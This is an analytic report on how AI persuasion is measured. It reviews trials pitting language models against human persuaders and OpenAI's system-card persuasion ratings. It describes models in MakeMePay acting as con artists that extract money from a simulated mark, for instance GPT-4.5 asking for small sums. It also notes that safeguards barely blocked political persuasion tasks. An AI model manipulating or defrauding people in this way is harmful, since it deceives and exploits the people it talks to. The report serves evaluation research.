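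In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

### How the verdict changes with the comparator

The table sets out the trials by human comparator. "Equal" means only that the researchers found no significant difference.

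| Human comparator | Exchange | Model | Model compared with human | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers of messages on vaccine convenience (*A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*) | Written | GPT-4 | Lower ratings | Below |
| Political consultants, left-leaning messages (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Written | GPT-4 | Within 1.5 points | Equal |
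| Same consultants, right-leaning messages | Written | GPT-4 | 3.4 to 6.3 points higher | Above |
| Online participants on a flat fee (Salvi and colleagues) | Live text | GPT-4 | Odds 22% higher, not significant | Equal |
| Same participants | Live text | GPT-4 with personal data | Odds 81% higher | Above |
| Online participants paid by results (Liu and colleagues) | Live text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 points higher | Above |
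| Same participants | Live text | DeepSeek v3 | 3.2 points higher, not significant | Equal |
| Advocate in a campaign video (Chen and colleagues) | Video against live text | Four models from 2025 | 6.8 points higher | Above |
| Members of the public (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Live text | Leading models, 2025–26 | 8.2 points higher | Above |
| Professional canvassers (same trial) | Live text | Leading models, 2025–26 | 5.9 points higher | Above |
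| Tournament's top performers (same trial) | Live text | Leading models, 2025–26 | 5.6 points higher | Above |
| Elite debaters (same trial) | Live text | Leading models, 2025–26 | 4.6 points higher | Above |
| Elite debaters after coaching (same trial) | Live text | Leading models, 2025–26 | 4.1 points higher | Above |
| Elite debaters after coaching (same trial) | Live text | Same models, held to human length and speed | No difference | Equal |

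In the 2026 trial, better human persuaders halved the models' lead. The tournament's top performers differed from ordinary members of the public in selection, pay and practice, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of pay alone. The models also changed over the period. Two of the four ties involve GPT-4, the oldest model in the table. Anthropic's 2024 study of model-written arguments, which Liu and colleagues cite, found each generation of models more persuasive than the last.

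Some of the ties are more informative than others. Under a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, the models held to human length and speed count as comparable to the coached debaters, because the confidence interval rules out a shortfall of more than 1.7 points. The interval for GPT-4 without personal data is too wide to support a similar conclusion.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that models and humans were about equally persuasive on average. It pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. About three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average describes few of them well. Hölbling and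 colleagues suggest that the model, the topic and the use of live conversation explain much of this variation, but they warn that 12 estimates are too few to separate these causes. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is a poor guide to the models that Chen and colleagues and the 2026 trial tested.

### Length and speed

The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) paired some participants with a model that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about as much as a debater. Under these limits, the model no longer had a lead over the coached debaters.

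The researchers attribute the lead to the number of factual claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the persuader's share of inaccurate claims.

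The other trials fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4 tied with the consultants on left-leaning messages of equal length, and it tied with Salvi and colleagues' debaters when told to write only one or two sentences at each stage. Claude wrote about 70 words per quiz question, compared with 14 for humans, and was more persuasive. DeepSeek is an exception, because it wrote 51 words per question but had no significant overall lead.

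A model's lead over human persuaders should count towards a capability threshold even if it comes from the model's speed. OpenAI's levels refer to the effect of a model's content, and the company's argument about commoditization depends on models producing that content with almost no effort. A campaign also has no reason to slow its chatbot down, although testing a model at human speed shows where its lead comes from.

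However, the experiment itself caused some of the humans' slowness. The 2026 platform blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared paragraph. The canvassers also normally work by voice and in person, where rapport may count for more. All the persuaders were strangers to their partners, and people may listen differently to a friend or their doctor.

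Many studies also make humans defend positions they don't hold. In an experiment for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders argued against their own first answer in 48% of trials. Salvi and colleagues found no significant sign that defending such positions weakened their debaters, though the subsample who argued for what they believed was small.

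### Paid attention and reported belief

Forced attention probably inflates the models' effect more than the humans', because the models' lead depends on people taking in a lot of text. Participants in the 2026 trial earned about £12 an hour for the conversation, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement test. Someone at home might stop reading after the second 300-word reply.

The participants are a narrow group. Akbulut and colleagues observe that earlier work concentrated on public policy and on samples from the United States and Britain, mostly from online survey panels. The 2026 trial also used such a panel, but within it the models' lead was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined.

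Many of the topics carry low stakes. In a working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues screened out propositions that were technical or needed research. Those that remained included whether the American penny should stay in circulation. GPT-4's lead when it had personal data was no longer significant on the topics where opinions were strongest, although each group of topics had only a third of the debates. In the 2026 trial, the models led on all ten policy questions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

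Most of the outcomes are answers to survey questions, and people can report a new opinion out of politeness or because they guess what the researcher wants. Even sincere answers may not predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested attitudes and actions separately, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that effects on the two can be uncorrelated. They also cite its finding that conversations dense with information were less effective at moving people to political action, so they gave Claude a different prompt in the donation experiment, about what each gift would achieve. The donations are better evidence than a rating, but they involved at most a pound that the participant had just received.

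Salvi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments responded, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The models were still 1.5 points ahead, but an evaluator using a two-point margin would now call the two comparable. The effect on donations had disappeared for both after about four and a half months.

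### The elicitation gap

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised worst-case tests on specially tuned models, whereas the trials in the table used ordinary models with written instructions. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in such a test and what a determined user could get from it.

The choice of prompt can greatly change how persuasive a model appears. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared eight prompting strategies and found that telling a model to supply plenty of information worked best. Hackenburg and colleagues used that strategy in their policy experiments. When Chen and colleagues tried the same prompt in place of a plain request to persuade, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. An evaluator who tested GPT-5 with only the information prompt would have missed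 almost half of the effect it had with the plain request.

In *The Levers*, additional training aimed at persuasion raised models' effect by up to 51%, but the study had no human persuaders. The trials with human persuaders did not tune their models this way, and some even restricted the model, as Salvi and colleagues did with their limit of one or two sentences. A helpful chatbot may also give in to the person it is supposed to persuade. For a later experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the researchers dropped the six questions on which their model had conceded most often.

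Poorly motivated or badly equipped humans can produce a false "above" result. Weak elicitation of the model cannot, though it can turn a true "above" into an "equal". The 2026 trial is persuasive on this point because the researchers put far more effort into the humans than into the models. The models were given a prompt, while the coached debaters had about 16 hours of paid preparation and seven hours of live practice.

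In Chen and colleagues' first study, the chatbots carried out the persuasion task in every conversation, and in the second, one model refused once. The safeguards in the companies' released models therefore did almost nothing to prevent this kind of political persuasion, so a model's pre-mitigation and post-mitigation ratings would be much the same for such requests.

### What researchers may not test

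University ethics committees would not approve a trial that talked people out of their savings or away from medical treatment. Participants must consent, which tells them they are in an experiment, and researchers have to keep any harm small. Salvi and colleagues describe their own setting as "controlled, harmless". Liu and colleagues allowed slightly more harm, since the quiz takers whom Claude misled earned less than they could have. They had warned everyone beforehand that a partner's advice might not be helpful, which a real fraudster would not do.

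These limits matter little for opinions on tuition fees but more for the scams that OpenAI mentioned in its rationale for the Medium level, because people's willingness to give away a £1 bonus is poor evidence of whether they would transfer £1,000 to a stranger. Ethical caution also restricts what other researchers can check. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow its transcripts to be shared, partly because they contain personal data and partly because records of which conversations persuaded people could be used to train more persuasive models.

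### Whether models have reached Medium

The leading models of late 2025 had reached the Medium level in text conversation. OpenAI's definition required an effect comparable to a conversation with "a typical randomly-assigned individual", and the 132 members of the public in the 2026 trial fit that description closely. The models beat them by 8.2 points (confidence interval 6.7 to 9.7). This result satisfies all three readings of "comparable". Better typing conditions would have to almost triple the humans' effect to close the gap.

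The evidence on articles is weaker, because none of these trials used an op-ed from a reputable newspaper and the consultants' messages are only a rough substitute. But OpenAI listed the op-ed and the conversation as alternatives, so a model that matches either one qualifies.

The case is weaker for GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model when the company published the framework. GPT-4 matched political consultants in short messages, but the results were inconclusive when it debated people live without their personal data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed paid human persuaders, which suggests that models had passed ordinary people by late 2024, at least on quiz questions.

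In the same trials, models also beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, which puts them well above Medium. OpenAI defined no level for that result. Its next comparator was the "country-wide change agent", and none of the people in these trials was trying to influence a whole country.

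## Assigning a level to a model: OpenAI's ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

While outside researchers were setting up these trials, OpenAI was rating its own models. It published the results in system cards, the reports it releases with new models on their abilities and safety tests. Five cards from August 2024 to early 2025 contain persuasion ratings. OpenAI rated every model in them Medium, but gave GPT-4o's voice a separate rating of Low.

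### GPT-4o: Medium for text, Low for voice

GPT-4o can converse in speech as well as text, so OpenAI tested the two separately. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), participants in the text trial read articles written by GPT-4o or chatted with it about selected political topics, and OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI concluded that the model's text had "marginally crossed into medium risk".

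OpenAI's description doesn't make clear what counted as a win, so three wins out of twelve could be weak or strong evidence of GPT-4o's persuasiveness. If any higher average counted, a model exactly as persuasive as the professionals would win about six, so three would suggest that GPT-4o was slightly worse. If only statistically significant leads counted, an equally persuasive model would usually win none, so three would show that GPT-4o outperformed the professionals on some topics.

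For the voice trial, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. Participants either listened to an audio clip voiced by GPT-4o or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human ones. All participants lived in states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the experiment could not affect a close result.

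When OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later, it found a remaining effect of 0.8% for GPT-4o's conversations and −0.72% for its clips. The negative figure presumably means a slight shift away from the side the clip supported. After this survey, the participants heard clips arguing for the opposite side, to undo any remaining influence.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice Low after finding that it "was not more persuasive than a human". This wording is closer to the template scorecard, where a tie counted towards Low, than to the 2023 definitions, which required only parity for Medium. The Low rating may still be right, since the voice had only 65% of the effect of the human conversations, but the ratio alone isn't enough to tell. GPT-4o fell short by 3.5 points if the human conversations moved people by 10 points, but by only about a third of a point if they moved people by one point.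 Most evaluators would call the two comparable in the second case.

The two ratings don't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in voice than in text, because OpenAI tested them differently. It compared the text with professional articles and measured opinions on political topics, but compared the voice with human speakers and measured party preference. OpenAI also didn't compare the text chatbots with human conversation partners, which was the comparison that the framework gave as an example of Medium.

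OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion before safeguards and Low in every other category. A model's overall rating was its highest category rating, so the few comparisons behind its persuasion rating made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model.

### o1-preview and o1-mini: the ChangeMyView test

A month later, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, and rated both Medium for persuasion. OpenAI's *o1 system card* says this was because their written arguments were about as persuasive as human text on the same topics but did not outperform "top human writers". OpenAI now treated a result of "similar to humans" as Medium, though it had rated GPT-4o's voice Low for being "not more persuasive than a human".

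OpenAI also replaced the opinion surveys with a new set of tests. The main one used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with four million members. A member posts an opinion with reasons, for example that guests should take off their shoes at the door, and others try to change the poster's mind. If a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta".

OpenAI collected existing posts and "existing persuasive human responses" to them, then had its models write replies. Human evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades. The result for each model was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model had a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI called this probability a percentile and counted anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

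The older GPT-3.5 scored 50.2%, which is parity with the forum, and GPT-4o scored 78.1%. o1-preview scored 81.8% with safeguards and 75.7% without them, while o1-mini scored 69.5% with them and 68.4% without. The safeguards therefore did not make the models' arguments less convincing.

The human comparator is hard to place on OpenAI's scale. Forum members who enjoy arguing are not typical individuals, and the word "persuasive" suggests that OpenAI selected their better replies, perhaps those that had earned deltas. If so, the models beat a stronger group than the Medium level required. But the members were unpaid and may have written in haste, and OpenAI mentions no limit on the length of the models' replies. The models' training data may also have included some of the old posts and the winning replies.

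The evaluators were also not the people whose minds the replies were meant to change. A delta records a change of mind by the person who held the opinion, whereas OpenAI's grades record how persuasive a bystander found the reply. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses the same forum and asks language models to predict, as outside observers, whether a reply changed the original poster's mind. Those predictions can be checked against the poster's own verdict, which OpenAI could not have for replies that its models wrote after the discussion was over.

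### What the percentile means

Suppose a model's reply beats a random human reply 85% of the time. If the grades of both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, this probability *p* gives the distance *d* between the two averages, in standard deviations:

*d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, and the √2 is needed because the grades of both replies vary. For *p* = 0.85, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.04 and *d* is about 1.5, which means the model's average grade is about 1.5 standard deviations above the human average.

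That is a large gap in grades, but it doesn't show how many people change their minds. A model that persuaded one reader in a hundred and a model that persuaded one in three could both score 85%, if evaluators preferred their replies to the human ones equally often. The op-ed effects measured by Coppock and colleagues averaged half a standard deviation among online workers. That figure can't be compared directly with an 85% score, because it measures readers' opinions, while the score measures the grades that evaluators gave to texts.

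The word "percentile" is also misleading. Under the same assumptions, the average reply from a model with an 85% score would outrank about 93% of human replies, because the 85% also reflects the model's weaker replies. The average reply from a model at OpenAI's 95% threshold would be at about the 99th percentile of human replies. A model's score matches the percentile of its average reply only if all its replies are equally good.

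A five-point scale may put the 95% line out of reach, because a model's reply can at best tie with a human reply graded 5. If each reply gets one grade and ties don't count as wins, a model can't exceed 95% when more than 5% of the human replies have the top grade. If a tie counts as half a win, the same is true when more than 10% of them do. OpenAI did not explain how it counted ties, so a score below 95% could be due to the scale as much as to the model's persuasiveness.

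In another test of the o1 models, people compared two short political messages, as if reading them on social media, and chose the more persuasive. Both messages came from OpenAI's models, so the test measured progress between models without a human comparator. Against GPT-4o, o1-preview with safeguards won about 54% of the time and o1-mini about 47%. OpenAI took the similar model rankings in the two tests as a sign of robustness. But both tests relied on people's judgments of how persuasive a text seemed, so both could be wrong about which texts change minds. This is a real possibility because Hayes and Meader later found that message quality is a poor guide to persuasion.

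### MakeMePay and MakeMeSay

The remaining two tests involved no people. In MakeMePay, two language models held a conversation, one as a con artist and the other as the victim, or "mark". OpenAI told the con artist that it was a successful swindler who must get a payment, and told the mark that it had just received $100 and should use it rationally. GPT-4o always played the mark. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often the con artist got a payment and what share of the total $100,000 it collected.

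In MakeMeSay, one model, the manipulator, receives a codeword such as "crate" and tries to get another model to say it. The manipulator may not say the codeword first, and it wins only if the other model says it and then, on learning about the game, can't guess which word it was. GPT-4o was again the target, and OpenAI ran 32 games for each codeword.

Getting someone to say "crate" is harmless, so models have no reason to refuse, and OpenAI could measure their skill without interference from safety training. MakeMePay scores also depend on whether the model is willing to act as a con artist. o1-mini obtained a payment in 14.8% of conversations before safeguards and 0.7% afterwards, and OpenAI attributes such drops mainly to refusals. GPT-4o's score of 1.1% may therefore mean that it was bad at the task or that it often refused.

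The table gives the published results for the models in the five cards. GPT-4o's figures come from the o1 card, because OpenAI did not report these tests when it rated GPT-4o.

| Model | ChangeMyView score | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMePay: share of the money | MakeMeSay: games won | Persuasion level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% | Medium (text), Low (voice) |
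| o1-mini, before safeguards | 68.4% | 14.8% | 2.1% | 48.1% | Medium |
| o1-preview, before safeguards | 75.7% | 25.8% | 4.6% | 49.8% | Medium |
| o3-mini, before safeguards | 80–90% | 79% | 9% | 73% | Medium |
| Deep research, as released | 80–90% | 36% | 21% | 24% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5, as released | Not reported | 57% | Below 21% | 72% | Medium |

### o3-mini: the same level with much higher scores

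OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. The *o3-mini System Card* (2025) rates it Medium for almost the same reason as the o1 card, that it persuades at a human level but no better than top human writers. On ChangeMyView, OpenAI now reported only a range, 80–90%, for o3-mini, GPT-4o and the full version of o1. In the comparison of short political messages, the latest GPT-4o beat o3-mini.

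Some of the older scores had changed since September. Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* reported that OpenAI now put GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile, down from 50.2%, and o1-mini at the 77th, up from about 69%. OpenAI had cautioned that its comparison scores came from the latest versions of its live models and might vary slightly. But GPT-3.5 dated from 2022 and its score fell by 12 points, so a different set of human replies or evaluators is a likelier explanation. The change took GPT-3.5 from equalling the forum's members to being clearly worse than them, which is roughly the difference between Medium and Low on OpenAI's scale.

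In MakeMePay, o3-mini before safeguards got a payment in 79% of conversations, three times as often as o1-preview. It collected only 9% of the money, or about $11 per payment compared with $18 for o1-preview. It also won 73% of its MakeMeSay games, but neither increase changed OpenAI's rating.

OpenAI tested a near-final version of o3-mini on the two tests that needed human evaluators, and the final model on everything else. It judged that the small improvements made in between did not affect the results. That may well be true for o3-mini, but late training can make a noticeable difference in at least some areas. According to the o1 card, the final o1-preview solved 43% of the easiest hacking challenges, up from 26.7% for the near-final version.

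The Safety Advisory Group gave o3-mini the same level before and after safeguards "to err on the side of caution", as it had with the o1 models. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to refuse political persuasion tasks and increased its monitoring, but the group did not have to prove that these measures worked because it did not lower the rating for them. The rules allowed release at Medium, so this approach did not prevent o3-mini's release, but it would have done so if the model had been rated High before safeguards.

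### Deep research: a rating based on cost

Deep research, OpenAI's next release, is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. It scored in the same 80–90% range on ChangeMyView, and OpenAI again rated it Medium, but for a new reason. According to OpenAI's *deep research system card*, the model wrote "impressive structured arguments" but was ill-suited to mass persuasion because it needed a lot of computing power, answered slowly and had low usage limits. Anyone planning such a campaign would probably choose a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

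This fits OpenAI's 2023 argument about commoditization, but the level definitions gave the company no basis for lowering a model's rating because it was slow or expensive. A rating that depends on price can also become outdated even if the model stays the same, because the developer may cut the price or raise the usage limits. The 2026 trial by Hackenburg and colleagues is also evidence against the remark about wordiness, since the models' lead in that trial came from their long replies.

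In the same card, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion. It argued that real influence also depends on how content is personalized, distributed at scale and presented over time, and noted that the influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. Of its published tests, only the voice trial's follow-up covered any of these factors, and it measured how long the effect of a single exposure lasted, not the effect of repeated exposure.

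The card at first seemed to link this work to OpenAI's decision about whether to offer the model through its API, which lets other companies build on its models. OpenAI then said that it had worded the passage incorrectly and that the two were unrelated, according to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*.

In the two games, OpenAI tested only the released version of deep research, without web browsing. It reasoned that this version already represented "the maximum capability elicitation" because it did not refuse the tasks. But a model that agrees to play a con artist may not be playing as well as it could, and the 2023 framework had promised tests on fine-tuned versions as well.

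### GPT-4.5: Medium without a human comparison

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model when it appeared in early 2025. OpenAI rated it Medium for persuasion, citing its "state-of-the-art performance on our contextual persuasion evals", meaning MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. The *GPT-4.5 system card* reports no other persuasion tests. Neither test compared the model with human-written articles or forum replies, or with a human conversation partner, although the framework defined Medium by such a comparison.

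GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations, which OpenAI described as the highest rate. OpenAI found that the model had developed a strategy of asking for small sums, such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100". Deep research was paid less often, in 36% of conversations, but it collected 21% of the money, or about $58 per payment if both figures come from the same run. Which model ranks higher depends on whether an evaluator counts payments or dollars, and OpenAI did not specify which mattered for the rating.

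Even so, the Medium rating was probably correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from a competitor, outperformed paid human persuaders in the trial by Liu and colleagues, so it would be surprising if GPT-4.5 could not match ordinary people. But that conclusion is based on what is known about similar models, because GPT-4.5's scores in the two games don't measure how well it persuades people.

### Why a simulated target is a weak stand-in for a person

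In MakeMePay, GPT-4o plays the mark, and its $100 exists only in its instructions. Unlike a person, it has no rent to pay, no memory of earlier scams and no relative to call for advice. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, so GPT-4o may agree to a request for $3 largely because of that training rather than because it was persuaded. A person who had just received $100 might stop replying instead.

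People also have weaknesses that GPT-4o lacks. A swindler can exploit loneliness, fear or exhaustion, and can build trust over several months. OpenAI described its scores as lower bounds on capability because better prompting or training could raise them. That is a fair point about the model doing the persuading, but it doesn't establish a lower bound on success against people. A model's score against GPT-4o may be higher or lower than it would be against people, and the test doesn't show which.

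Testing models against the same target makes it possible to compare them, but a high score may partly reflect tactics that work on GPT-4o in particular. To interpret the scores, OpenAI could have had human con artists try to deceive GPT-4o, or had the models try to deceive people. Either test would have provided the human baseline that the framework called for, and the second would also have shown whether GPT-4o gives in more easily than people do.

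The results in the table suggest that success against a simulated target is different from success with human evaluators. Before safeguards, o1-preview scored 25.8% on MakeMePay, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on ChangeMyView. Deep research was among the top models on ChangeMyView but did worse than GPT-4o at MakeMeSay. ChangeMyView has problems of its own, so these results don't prove that the games are less accurate, but the games and ChangeMyView cannot both be good measures of a single ability to persuade.

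Researchers have tried to make simulated targets more lifelike. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), the model playing the target receives a topic and a belief score from 0 to 100, taken from a survey response, and has to write as the respondent would, even where the respondent is wrong. This gives it an opinion to defend, which OpenAI's mark did not have. The paper also tests whether a model will attempt to persuade someone of something harmful at all, which depends less on a realistic target. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) aims to make models better at imitating how people behave in persuasion games, which suggests that they don't yet do it well.

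### Fast tests and slow ones

OpenAI had practical reasons to use the two games. It had promised to test often, and an automated test can run on every version of a model without recruiting anyone. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and again on the launched model. Because both players are models, there are no participants who must give consent or hear opposing arguments afterwards, and a model can try to defraud GPT-4o without anyone losing money.

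Human trials are hard to fit into a release schedule. METR, which tested the o1 models for OpenAI, received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and worked on it until 9 September. OpenAI had access to its own model for longer, but a follow-up survey like the one for GPT-4o's voice takes a week, plus the time needed to recruit participants and analyse their answers.

Money is a smaller obstacle. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, participants' pay for a thousand 14-minute conversations would come to about £2,800. Human persuaders, recruitment fees and a control group would add to this, but a company that trains frontier models can afford it. Even so, the company could not easily get a result on the day the model is finished.

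A developer could run a game like MakeMePay on every version of a model and start a human trial when the score jumps. This works only if the score rises along with real persuasive effect, and the only way to check is to put several models through both kinds of test. OpenAI's published results would have been a poor trigger for such a trial, because the level stayed the same when the MakeMePay score jumped from 1.1% to 79%. The system cards also don't show whether real persuasive effect changed.

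### What score would have meant High

No card gives the score that would have moved a model across the decisive boundary from Medium to High. OpenAI wrote that it had used "pre-registered thresholds" for GPT-4o, meaning thresholds fixed before it saw the results. This guards against adjusting the thresholds to suit the model, but OpenAI did not publish them, so outsiders could not check what they were or how close GPT-4o came to them.

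From the o1 models onwards, OpenAI described its tests as "indicators" that linked results to possible risk levels. When a model met or approached an indicator threshold, the Safety Advisory Group analysed the data further before deciding on a risk level. There is a good case for using judgement when tests are this imperfect, but it meant that even a score above the unpublished threshold would not automatically have given a model a High rating.

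The most specific number in the cards is the 95th percentile on ChangeMyView, but OpenAI never connected it to a level. It called performance above the 95th percentile "superhuman", a word the 2023 framework had used for Critical. It also wrote the threshold as ">95th" for the o1 models and deep research but as "»95th", or far above the 95th, for o3-mini. OpenAI could have rated a model at the 96th percentile Medium, High or Critical without contradicting anything it had published.

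OpenAI implied another standard in its summaries for the o1 models and o3-mini, which noted that the models did not outperform "top human writers" and did not reach High. Top writers are far more practical to test against than a "country-wide change agent", because an evaluator can hire them. But none of the tests in those cards included a separate group of top writers, only replies from a Reddit forum. The professional articles in the GPT-4o trial were the closest to such a group, and OpenAI did not report repeating that trial with the newer models.

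OpenAI was clearer about what would count as High in other categories. In the deep research card, it warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats and said that this would cross the High threshold. Readers who disagreed with that forecast still knew what event to watch for. For persuasion, OpenAI published MakeMePay scores that showed a very large increase between models, but it rated all of them Medium and never said what result would have changed the rating. It later deleted the Low and Medium levels from the framework.

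## Testing the upper levels: national influence and persuading almost anyone

The upper two of OpenAI's four levels measure different things from the lower two. For Low and Medium, an evaluator measures how much one message or conversation persuades one person. High compares the model with a national actor, whose influence also depends on how many people it reaches. Critical depends on what share of people the model can persuade to act, and on how strongly they resist. Trials like those that put the leading models above Medium therefore can't show how close a model is to High or Critical.

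### What a "country-wide change agent" could be

For OpenAI to rate a model High, the model's content had to be "empirically comparable" in effect to a country-wide change agent. Testing this would require measuring the agent's effect as well as the model's. The framework doesn't identify the agent, and the obvious candidates have little in common.

A party's election campaign is the easiest to measure, because political scientists have run many experiments on campaigns. It contacts millions of people, mostly briefly, through letters, calls, visits and advertisements.

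A national broadcaster reaches the same people day after day. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Persuasion* that scholars have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure but build up over many. To compare a model with a broadcaster, an evaluator would have to expose the same participants to both for weeks.

The leader of a political movement has followers who already trust them and an organization that can act. Politicians can also win support in ways that don't depend on how well they argue. Kalla and Broockman note that candidates can change their positions, choose what information to reveal and influence news coverage. Comparing a model's texts with a leader's speeches would leave out most of these advantages.

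### A formula for total influence

Whichever agent an evaluator chooses, its total influence *I* depends on four quantities:

*I* = *N* × *e* × *s* − *o*

*N* is the number of people reached, *e* the effect per person (the net share who change their minds), *s* the share of those changes that last until they matter, for example until election day, and *o* the number of changes that opponents undo.

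Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks once with each of 3 million voters. For every 100 conversations, three more people support the campaign's candidate than would have otherwise, and half of these changes last. If opponents do nothing, the campaign gains 3,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 45,000 supporters, or 0.03% of an electorate of 150 million. The table shows how this result changes if the model is more persuasive or the campaign reaches more people.

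| Case | People reached | Net changes per 100 | Lasting changes | Share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 million | 3 | 45,000 | 0.03% |
| Model twice as persuasive | 3 million | 6 | 90,000 | 0.06% |
| A tenth of the reach | 300,000 | 3 | 4,500 | 0.003% |
| Ten times the reach | 30 million | 3 | 450,000 | 0.3% |
| Two-thirds of the electorate | 100 million | 3 | 1.5 million | 1% |

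Persuasion trials measure *e*, and *s* if researchers resurvey participants later. They do not measure reach, *N*, because researchers recruit the audience and pay for its attention. Yet reach probably affects the answer more. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The trial by Hackenburg and colleagues is consistent with this, since even leading models had less than three times the effect of ordinary members of the public.

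Experiments also leave out *o*. Kalla and Broockman explain that when researchers randomly assign individual voters to receive a campaign's message, the opposing campaign can't direct its reply only at those voters. Any reply reaches the control group too, so the experiment measures the message's effect but not how much of it the opponent's response would cancel. If two parties had the same model and reach, each might undo most of the other's gains. An evaluator could get some idea of this canceling effect by having two copies of a model argue opposite sides to the same participant.

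Even an accurate total would not show whether the influence mattered. The 45,000 supporters would make no difference in a landslide, but 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election.

### What real campaigns achieve

Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments is the best evidence on how persuasive a party campaign would be as the human comparator. Forty of the experiments came from earlier research, and nine were their own studies of door-to-door canvassing by the organization Working America in 2015 and 2016. The nine new studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. Because these conversations were face to face, the researchers could be confident that voters had received the message, but the average effect on candidate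 choice was zero.

The earlier experiments close to a general election gave a best estimate of one voter persuaded in 800, and the most optimistic estimate was one in 175. At those rates, 3 million contacts would gain between about 3,750 and 17,000 votes, well below the 45,000 in the example.

Contact more than two months before an election had a larger effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect didn't last. In one experiment, television advertising moved voters by 5.4 percentage points at first and −0.2 points when researchers measured again later. In another, letters moved them by 3.0 points at first and −0.7 later. Neither later figure was distinguishable from zero, so the lasting share *s* was close to zero for these campaigns.

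Kalla and Broockman attribute these results to party loyalty and to how much voters already know by election day. They found two experiments with clear effects close to a general election, but the methods would be hard to scale up. In one, the candidates knocked on doors themselves, and in the other, the campaign first surveyed voters to find those it could persuade.

Advertising has similarly small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In most weeks between March and election day, some participants saw campaign advertisements and others saw an advertisement for car insurance. On average, the campaign advertisements changed opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7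 percentage points. The effect on voting intention was not statistically significant.

They also looked for conditions under which advertising worked much better, and found none. Attacks and positive messages had similar effects. The effects were also similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and among people inside and outside the most contested states. The differences between individual advertisements were no larger than chance would produce.

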